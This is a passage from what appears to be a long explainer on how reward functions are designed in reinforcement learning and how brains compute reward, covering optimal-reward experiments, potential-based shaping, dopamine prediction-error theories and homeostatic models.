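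The best reward also leads the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so using both boxes yields more meals. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. As with thirst, some candidate rewards produced agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

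Psychologists would call the early box-opening *intrinsically motivated*, because the agent does it for its own sake. Singh and colleagues conclude that a reward for opening boxes differs from a reward for food only in degree. In nature, even eating only helps to predict reproduction, and play predicts it less directly.

The agent cannot foresee that food will appear, but the search measures fitness over whole lives, including the second half. A reward for opening boxes is selected because earlier agents that learned from it did well later in life. The reward would be useless if the boxes always stayed empty.

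### What the reward contains and what the agent learns

Singh and colleagues propose that the reward function captures what stays the same across environments, such as that water makes eating possible or that food comes in boxes. Each agent then learns a value function that captures the particulars of its own environment, such as which corner has the water and how to get there. Ackley and Littman's agents instead inherited an evaluation of states, which is closer to a value function than to a reward function.

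The experiments fit this proposal but hardly test it, because none of the candidate rewards could depend on the agent's location. The agent could deal with the positions of the food, water and boxes only by learning. A stronger test would allow rewards for particular squares and compare grids where the food moves between lives with grids where it is always in the same corner. If the proposal is right, a reward for visiting that corner should do best only when the food is always there.

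### How much of the gain comes from exploration

The simplest fitness-based rewards, which gave a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect the agents explored too little. Every Q-value starts within 0.001 of zero. If an agent gets zero reward until its first meal, these values hardly change, so apart from occasional random moves it keeps choosing whichever actions happened to start slightly higher.

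A small negative reward prevents this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of −0.05, one try lowers an action's estimate from about 0 to about −0.005. The untried actions now have higher estimates, so the agent tries one of them on its next visit. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but it makes the agent explore.

So part of the advantage over the simplest rewards did not come from recognising the importance of water or boxes. The rest is harder to explain away, because the best fitness-based rewards could also use negative numbers. In the boxes experiment they gave −0.005 or −0.01 for every hungry step, and they still did worse than rewards that took account of the boxes.

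In the 2010 paper, a second kind of learner needs a reward for exploration throughout its life. It lives on a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm hidden at the end of one. After the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, but it cannot see the worm from a distance and does not remember which corridors it has just checked. Its model therefore wrongly predicts food in places where it has found food before.

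The candidate rewards combined a term for eating with an exploration bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action in the same state after two steps earns a bonus of 0.5, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on exploration | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
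| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms found about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moved at random, because it kept returning to the places where its model predicted food. The best reward gave less for eating a worm than for taking an action the agent had not taken for a few steps, yet the agent with this reward ate hundreds of worms. The exploration bonus made it move on even though its model was still wrong.

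### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

This result suggests that the best reward depends on the learner's limitations. Sorg (2011) develops this idea for engineers in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. A designer has an *objective reward* that measures success, and can give the agent a different reward to learn from. An agent that could already maximize the objective reward would not benefit from a different one, so any improvement must come from compensating for a limitation.

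Sorg tested this by varying one limitation at a time. In one version of the corridor world, the agent could see the worm and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. It needed at most eight steps to reach the worm and eat it. An agent that planned zero steps ahead moved randomly whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more steps ahead gained nothing from a different reward. For agents in between, adding the exploration bonus helped considerably, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

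Better memory can still help an agent more than a better reward. When Sorg hid the worm again and ran agents for 200,000 steps, those with the best reward ate 75 worms per thousand steps, compared with 6 for agents that moved at random. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 115.

Lifespan is a limit too. In Sorg's fishing experiment, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. Fishing is hard to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

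| Lifespan (steps) | What the best reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | A small reward for worms and none for fish |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | A high reward for worms and a heavy penalty for fish |
| 26,000 and above | A high reward for fish and a heavy penalty for worms |

In the middle range, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to make up for what it loses while learning. The best reward therefore makes fish unattractive, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. For longer lives, the best reward makes fish attractive and keeps the agent from eating the worm it needs as bait. Agents that learned from the designer's own values, with the best constant added, switched to fishing only at lifespans of about 40,000 steps. More random movement also delayed the switch, because it made the agent more likely to eat the worm on the way.

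These rewards can be harmful outside the conditions they were selected for. An agent with the reward chosen for a life of 25,000 steps would still avoid fish if it lived ten times as long. The search built the designer's knowledge of the agent's lifespan into the reward, and the agent cannot detect that the lifespan has changed.

A reward that addresses a general weakness may transfer better. One of Sorg's agents could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, so it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side. The best reward included a penalty for visiting places that the agent's model predicted badly. With it, the agent took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per thousand steps instead of 13.8. Sorg then used the same reward in a world where a fan blew the agent off course in a way its model could not represent. There the agent ate 78.2 worms per thousand steps, compared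 with 80.6 under a reward tuned to that world and 33.5 under the objective reward.

Sorg also compared rewards with evaluation functions like Shannon's, which score only the positions where a search stops. A reward can count at every step of the search. Any end-of-search evaluation can be rewritten as a reward, but some useful rewards can't be rewritten as end-of-search evaluations. In several tasks, including the board game Othello, agents with learned rewards played better than agents with learned end-of-search evaluations.

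All these comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the reward. Testing each of the 3,240 candidate rewards in the thirst experiment for a single life takes 243 million steps, and a reliable average requires many lives. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, describe the existing results as only "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, because they show only that better rewards exist. An engineer would also want to know whether the agent would have done better using the same computing power for learning or planning. This matters less for evolution, because the search took place over earlier generations.

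### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

Designers who add rewards by hand usually want to speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns to do. In a well-known failure from 1998, the designers of a simulated bicycle task gave the agent a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Squares four and five of the five-square game are enough to reproduce the problem. A win pays 1, and rewards shrink by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. A designer adds a bonus of 0.25 for each step from square four to square five. A player on square four who goes straight to victory collects 0.25 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.15. A player who steps back and forth between the two squares forever collects 0.25 on every second step, which adds up to

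0.25 + 0.9² × 0.25 + 0.9⁴ × 0.25 + … = 0.25/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.32.

The bonus has made it better never to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Let square five have a potential of 0.25, and let square four and the end of the game have a potential of 0. Stepping from four to five now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, but stepping back costs 0.25. Winning from square five pays 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

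| Total reward, starting from square four | Go straight to a win | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward | 0.90 | 0 |
| With 0.25 for each step to square five | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 0.90 | 0 |

The general proof takes one line. Along any path from state s₀, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

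The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on. If the end of the game has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This amount depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so it shifts the totals for all behaviours equally and leaves their order unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong behaviour optimal.

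Ackley and Littman's agents learned from changes in an evaluation, so the same cancellation gave them less to gain from going in circles. It also removes the bonus for staying on the stepping stone in Marklund and colleagues' example. With a discount of 0.99 and a potential of 5, an agent that stayed there would receive a bonus of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step, instead of 5.

The ideal potential is the true value function. In the example, square five is worth 1 and square four is worth 0.9. A step from four to five therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the winning step also earns 0, while a step back from five to four earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Every mistake brings an immediate penalty. But anyone who knew these values would not need to train the agent, so designers use rough estimates based on the distance to the goal, for example.

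In 2003, Wiewiora proved that for learners such as Q-learning, a potential-based bonus has exactly the same effect on every update as using Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. The bonus gives the learner a head start, and experience gradually replaces the initial estimates.

Singh and colleagues point out a drawback of this safety in the 2010 paper. The guarantee concerns the behaviour that is optimal in the long run, which their agents did not live long enough to learn. In the boxes experiment, the effect of a potential-based bonus could fade before any food appeared. In the corridors, the agent's plan was already the best one according to its faulty model, so a bonus that preserves the best plan would have left it stuck. The exploration reward helped because it changed what the agent was trying to do.

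Many engineers accept the risk. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes in robot learning have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Barto also co-wrote both papers on optimal rewards, and he and his colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by intuition. The best rewards they found contained a good deal of "how", but each had outperformed thousands of alternatives in tests over whole lifetimes.

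### Rewarding fitness directly

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reward from fitness instead of searching for it. They argue that searching for rewards takes a lot of computation, because agents must learn throughout their lives in an inner loop while evolution adjusts their rewards in an outer one. Evolved rewards also lag behind, because the behaviour that leads to survival and reproduction changes as other agents in the population improve.

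Evolution via Evolutionary Reward (EvER) is a method that removes the outer loop. The simulation rewards an agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies carried by its relatives. An agent therefore has a reason to help its relatives, especially those that share more of its genes. In two simple simulated worlds, agents trained this way survived and spread their genes better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Learning from a whole life, rather than only from its final score, may have helped.

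An animal could not have such a reward, because nothing in its body counts the copies of its genes in the population. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward has to come from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation.

Abrantes and colleagues compared a learner rewarded for fitness with an evolutionary algorithm, not with a learner that had an evolved reward, so their comparison doesn't show whether fitness is a better reward than one found by a search. They guarantee that accumulating their reward means increasing fitness, but they don't claim that it is the easiest reward to learn from. The agent in the corridors ate only one worm even though its reward was also perfectly aligned.

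### Learning the reward during a lifetime

Trying every candidate works for four numbers but not for a reward with thousands of adjustable parts. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime. The agent plans with its current reward, and its actions are then scored by the designer's objective reward. Because the planning procedure is known, the program can calculate how a slight change in each part of the agent's reward would alter the agent's choices. It then changes the agent's reward in the direction that should increase the objective reward. Each adjustment takes roughly as much computation as the agent's own planning.

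Barto (2010) describes a similar method that improves a reward over a range of tasks. The method started from random rewards and found good ones in the thirst and boxes experiments, among others, without going through a list of candidates.

These methods learn the agent's reward, but they still need an objective reward or a fitness score to learn it from. Like Samuel's program, they can also get stuck on a local peak.

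### Learning rules found by machines

The experiments so far keep the learning rule fixed and search for a better reward, but other researchers keep the task's own reward and search for a better way to learn from it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a system that discovers both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. People had previously designed value functions for the first purpose and temporal-difference learning for the second.

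Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled this up in DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. Each agent produces a policy, as usual, and extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change both its policy and its predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its updates don't help the agents learn anything useful.

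A large population of agents then learns from the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they perform, calculates which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change. After many repetitions, the meta-network becomes a learning rule that can train new agents in environments not used in its training.

The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents that used it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than agents that used any earlier human-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human-level play.

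The system had discovered the rule on these same games, so other tasks are a better test of how general it is. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 without further adjustment on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The rules beat or came close to the best existing methods across these benchmarks, and Disco103 was stronger than Disco57. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover them.

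Some of the predictions had a recognisable meaning. They identified events a moderate distance ahead, such as a large reward or a change in how varied the agent's choices would be. An ordinary value function doesn't predict that kind of change.

Every reward in DiscoRL still comes from the environment, such as the game's score in Atari. The score also shapes the learning rule, because the system improves the meta-network according to how much reward its agents obtain. DiscoRL can therefore discover better ways to increase the score, but it cannot determine whether a higher score is a worthwhile goal.

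Researchers have also searched for learning rules in other ways. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), a machine learned one part of a rule, and people then studied the result and wrote it as a formula, which is easier to inspect than DiscoRL's network. Language models can propose rules directly as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with evolution and other methods, because hardly anyone had tested them side by side. Li, Schultz and Hennes (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games in which several players have hidden information. People had previously refined such algorithms by hand, relying heavily on intuition.

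In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent might choose its own goals, as people do. He proposes a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent itself instead of an external task. His example is expected prediction error, the gap an agent expects between what it predicts and what it gets. Two agents in the same environment could then pursue different goals because they had learned different things. Both would still judge goals by expected prediction error, a standard that neither had learned.

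## Animals: inborn rewards and learned values

Food is a primary reward for a hungry rat, which means the rat doesn't have to learn that food is good. Injury is likewise painful from birth. Other things, such as sounds, places and actions, become good or bad as the rat learns that they predict food or injury. If a light keeps coming on before meals, the rat starts to approach the light, and a banknote becomes attractive to a person in much the same way. This is roughly the division that Singh and colleagues proposed, in which evolution supplies the reward function and each animal learns its own values.

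Neuroscientists know a good deal about how animals learn from rewards but much less about what counts as a reward, especially for people, who care about things no newborn could recognise, such as a friend's approval.

### Dopamine and surprise

Animals learn to predict a reward mainly when it surprises them. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicted the food. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

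*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine, signal this surprise to the rest of the brain. The evidence came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired just after the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

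The prediction error in temporal-difference learning (the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction) behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, a trained monkey fully expects it once the light comes on, and future rewards are not discounted.

| Event | Reward | Old prediction | New prediction | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before any training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
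| Light comes on after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Drop |

The light still causes an error after training because the monkey cannot tell when it will come on. The model predicts that if a sound regularly came before the light, the burst would move to the sound.

The neurons responded similarly to juice and to a piece of apple, but not to puffs of air on the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth. Their bursts therefore do not indicate which reward arrived, and much of the evaluation of punishments must come from other signals. Schultz and colleagues also describe a failure of this system, in which rats with an electrode in the pathways associated with these neurons press a bar to stimulate themselves, often preferring this to food and sex.

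### What does dopamine teach?

A stronger test of the theory is to change how much reward an animal can expect without giving it any. In a 2020 experiment described in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. When the researchers teleported a mouse closer to the reward, its dopamine rose briefly, and when they moved it further away, its dopamine fell. Temporal-difference learning predicts this because the value of the mouse's location changed, although no reward had arrived.

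Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival model in 2022, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this model, an animal that receives something important looks back to find out what came before it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a study from 2025, describes the central calculation:

association = memory of the cue when rewards arrive − memory of the cue at any time.

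If a tone is still in an animal's memory at 90% of rewards, but at only 10% of moments overall, the association between the tone and the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dopamine then signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish between the two models. Mice learned that odour A was followed by water 75% of the time. The researchers then gave some mice extra water without warning, and these mice began to lick less for odour A. Other mice received just as much extra water, but a new odour preceded it, and they licked for odour A as much as before. Dopamine responses to odour A fell sharply in the first group and only slightly in the second. Simple measures of how much odour A raises the chance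 of water are the same for both groups, so they can't explain the difference, and Qian and colleagues report that ANCCR can't either.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this result if the mice also assign a value to the wait between trials. If odour A is worth 0.75 and the wait is worth nothing, the odour produces an error of 0.75. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait to 0.3, the error falls to 0.45. When another odour announces the extra water, most of the added value belongs to that odour, and the wait stays nearly worthless. The simplest temporal-difference models give the wait no value and fail to predict the result, so the explanation depends on an assumption about how mice divide up time. Neural networks trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar division by themselves, which makes the assumption less arbitrary.

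*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that mice may learn the general rule that some odour comes before water. Extra water preceded by its own odour fits this rule, but unannounced water breaks it.

A finding about the speed of learning is harder for the standard theory to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Some mice waited about a minute between trials and others about ten minutes.

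| Wait between trials | Trials until dopamine responded to the tone | Trials until mice licked at the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 36 | 94 |
| 600 seconds | 3.6 | 8.8 |

When rewards were ten times further apart, the mice needed about a tenth as many trials, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. The pattern also held for intervals of 30 and 300 seconds, and when a shock replaced the sugar water. Temporal-difference learning does not explain why the step size α would grow in proportion to the time between rewards. A modeller could add that rule, but Burke and colleagues show that it follows naturally from a model that works backward from each reward.

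The best recent evidence for the standard theory comes from a study of the brain's wiring, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025). In it, mice smelled an odour and then received direct stimulation of their dopamine fibres instead of a natural reward. Their dopamine neurons gradually came to respond to the odour, and the neurons' activity dipped when the stimulation didn't follow, although both effects were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Certain neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, responded more and more to the odour, as a signal of learned value should.

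The researchers then stimulated those striatal neurons in mice that had learned nothing about the task. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dropped when it ended, so the circuit was comparing present activity with activity a moment earlier. The comparison matched a discount of about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. Earlier studies of mice had estimated 0.56 and about 0.9. This wiring may supply a discount in mice before any learning, whereas someone had to add one to the five-square game.

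In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a psychologist who took no part in the experiment, notes that it measured facial movements and did not show that the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says in the same article that the results do not completely rule it out. Namboodiri also co-authored the study on waiting times, while Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard produced both the odour experiment and the wiring study. It would help if researchers with no stake in either model repeated the key tests.

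In the 2020 study *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats learned which events followed the cues, including events of no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

On balance, something close to a temporal-difference error is still the best explanation of the bursts and dips, but the theory does not explain well how fast animals learn. Neither theory explains why juice matters to a monkey. The temporal-difference model takes the reward as given, and in ANCCR the search for causes starts when the animal detects something it already treats as important. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

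### Reward as progress towards a set point

One answer is that a reward is whatever brings the body closer to the state it needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body by a list of quantities H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as temperature, blood sugar and water. Each has a *set point*, h*, which is its ideal level. The animal's *drive* measures how far the body is from all its set points:

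D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

If something the animal consumes changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with need. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and a piece of food raises energy by one unit.

| Energy below set point | Water below set point | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
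|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 5.7 |

The same food brings a reward of 9 to a very hungry animal, 3 to a slightly hungry one and −1 to one that is already full. Thirst makes food less rewarding, as in the last row, and experiments have found that needs compete in this way. Under the formula, animals also prefer a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average amount. An animal five units short of energy gets a reward of 16 from two units of food. An even chance of four units or none brings an average reward of only 12, because four units would bring 24 and no food would bring 0.

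An animal that follows this reward could still put off eating for too long unless it discounts the future. With a discount of γ per step, its total reward comes to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is its drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are its drives after each later step. It cannot change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping all the later drives low. If γ is 1, the later drives cancel, as they do in the bonuses that Ng and colleagues devised, and only the first and last remain. An animal that starved for a month and then recovered would score as well as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount at all, though it does not explain why they discount by any particular amount.

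The theory also covers preparing for a need before it arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which reduces drive overall if the alcohol follows.

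### Tasting need instead of measuring it

Food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate K and calculates the reward from that estimate. An older experiment is consistent with this. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. The second group never switched to it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When animals got water by both routes at once, however, the total amount determined when they stopped.

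What the brain rewards can therefore differ from what the body needs. Animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. A built-in link between sweetness and energy worked well when sweet things were mostly fruit, but it misleads an animal that finds an artificial sweetener. The 2023 study *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt, where the dopamine response depends on both the taste and whether the animal lacks sodium.

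A reward for reducing need can also keep an animal away from fatal states it has never experienced. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, and could move one unit either way at each step. Every step away from the set point was punished immediately, and in a million steps the agent never strayed more than 40 units from it. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the furthest any got from the set point was 61 units. This works for dangers that build up gradually, such as cold or thirst, but it would not protect an animal from a cliff or a predator, which can kill a healthy animal suddenly.

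### Where the set points come from

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that this theory explains reward by the distance to a set point but leaves evolution to explain the set points and the shape of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin would accept this, since they suggest that evolution adjusts n, m and the set points. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution cannot be the final explanation, because it needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the starting point in chemistry, where two processes that would each stop on their own can keep each other going.

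The objection shows that the theory is incomplete, not that it is wrong. Evolution explains well why a thirsty rat finds water rewarding, and an account of the origin of life would add little to that explanation. Hamidi and Deacon concede that they have not shown how their chemistry could produce such processes in a brain.

Their other objection, which concerns the single number that the theory assigns to drive, is more fundamental. Some needs are limits that an animal must stay within. Suppose foraging brings ten units of food a day and a 2% risk of death, staying home brings neither, and the animal must keep its average risk to 1% or less. Its best plan is to forage half the time. No reward of the form "food minus a penalty for risk" makes this plan better than all others. If the penalty is below five units of food per percentage point, the animal should always forage, and if it is higher,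 the animal should never forage. At exactly five, every plan is equally good. How often real animals face such limits, or treat them this strictly, is an open question. Hamidi and Deacon also cite work from 2024 in which individual dopamine neurons carried different errors for different features of a task, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that reduces reward to one number.

### Signals, needs and goals

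People pursue truth, fairness and their children's happiness, and it is not obvious which part of this is reward. According to *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the question is hard because few things seem to meet both requirements for reward. To drive learning, reward has to be a simple inborn signal, but it should also be what an agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

De Font-Reaulx uses the term *nativism* for the view that reward is the inborn signal itself, the brain's response to things such as food, sex and injury. This view fits the neuroscience most directly, but de Font-Reaulx raises two objections. It treats science and love only as means of getting more of the signal, and it implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Rats with electrodes in their brains come close to that life, but people tend to regard such behaviour as a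 disorder and can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, points out in *Reward Function Design* that many people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would produce a strong reward, but taking it is a bad plan by their learned values. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects and so changes what they will find rewarding. These cases show that people do not simply seek the largest immediate reward, but they do not refute nativism, because a person could expect addiction to bring more pain than pleasure in the long run.

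Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), suggest that animals compare their present state with states they want to reach and try to reduce the distance. Hamidi and Deacon group this proposal with theories of bodily need. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a theory of acquired goals, in which reward is the satisfaction of whatever a person has come to want for its own sake. The two readings are compatible because a goal such as finishing a degree can work like a set point acquired later in life.

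However, the origin of acquired goals also needs explaining. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide. Batali and Grundy's argument about evaluations has the same structure and the same solution. A person's first goals can be inborn and later ones can grow out of them, but then the inborn goals are the basic ones. De Font-Reaulx also doubts that a single theory can treat the wish to prove a mathematical conjecture and the taste for calories as the same kind of thing, since they play such different roles in a mind.

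De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence of value. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. Similarly, the mind uses pleasure as evidence that something is probably good, and it pursues what is good. A person who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has revised their estimate of its value without any new pleasure or pain.

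Formally, the proposal is that the mind does not know θ, the fact that determines what has basic value, so it gives each possibility a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule after every reward signal. Suppose someone knows that a button produces pleasure whatever the truth about θ. The pleasure is then equally likely under every possibility and the probabilities don't change, so pressing the button teaches this person nothing about θ and achieves nothing. Simple temporal-difference learning would also arrive at the right values, provided the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically wrong, for example if it responds to sugar when what matters is healthy eating.

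This explains why people distrust artificial pleasure, but it doesn't remove the need for inborn evaluation. Before a mind can treat pleasure as evidence, it needs some initial assumption about what pleasure is evidence of, and it cannot have learned all such assumptions from pleasure. De Font-Reaulx also defines basic value by its role in motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes a mind's estimates of it accurate. If nothing does, it is hard to say in what sense the pleasure from the button is misleading.

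### How genes could point to a friend's approval

Genes can make sugar rewarding because taste receptors develop in a predictable place and can be wired to the reward system. No receptor detects a friend's approval, so a child has to learn what a friend is, who its friends are, and how each of them shows approval.

In *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make people value an abstract thing, or fear one such as death, by detecting the thought and attaching a feeling to it. A learned concept forms in connections that depend on the individual's experience, so no gene can specify in advance which cells will represent it. In Turner's view, genes have to work indirectly, through simple rewards that shape what a person learns to care about.

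The main support for this is an analogy with artificial neural networks, where researchers find it hard to locate a concept even when they can inspect the whole trained network. McGrath and colleagues located some chess concepts in AlphaZero, but they already had the right answers for the positions they used. Genes contain no such answers for an individual brain. The analogy is weaker where development arranges the brain in much the same way in everyone, and animals do recognise some things with very little experience. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving object they see, which is nearly always their mother. But this supports Turner's point about indirect influence, because the genes supply a crude test and the gosling learns the rest. That is why the zoologist Konrad Lorenz could get goslings to follow him instead.

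Byrnes develops this idea into an account of human social feelings. In the simplest example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere behind the sofa. The two situations have a lot in common, so a person who fears the first will also fear the second for a while. But if only the visible spider triggers the punishing signal, the learned fear of the hidden one should fade. Suppose the belief starts with a value of −0.6, and each harmless experience moves that value a tenth of the way to zero. After 20 experiences, the value is about −0.07. By the same process, closing one's eyes in front of a spider would eventually relieve the fear.

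Byrnes's solution is to put some of the learning before the reward signal. A part of the brain learns to predict, from whatever the person is thinking, when the inborn detector is about to fire, and its prediction also triggers the punishing signal. Believing there is a spider behind the sofa now brings a real punishment, so the fear can last. The detector supplies the right answers that genes lack by marking the person's current thoughts as thoughts about spiders each time it fires, and the brain can find its own concept from these examples.

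The same arrangement could make approval rewarding even when the person who approves is absent. Inborn circuits might respond to simple signs that another person is present and pleased, and a learned predictor could then respond to just the thought of that person's approval. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased immediately, although only their thoughts have changed. Byrnes thinks people constantly reward themselves this way by imagining how they look to others, and that the feeling is part of what we call pride.

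This is a hypothesis about brain circuits, and most of the evidence for it is everyday experience of this kind, which other theories could also explain. It also doesn't explain why the fear lasts. The predictor learns from the detector, so it should eventually learn that thinking about a hidden spider is not followed by the sight of one, and the fear should then fade. If the account is right, something must limit this later learning, and experiments would have to show what it is. Turner's argument and Byrnes's account are otherwise compatible, since both hold that genes are responsible for simple signals and that concepts are learned.

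### Pain as a check on learned estimates

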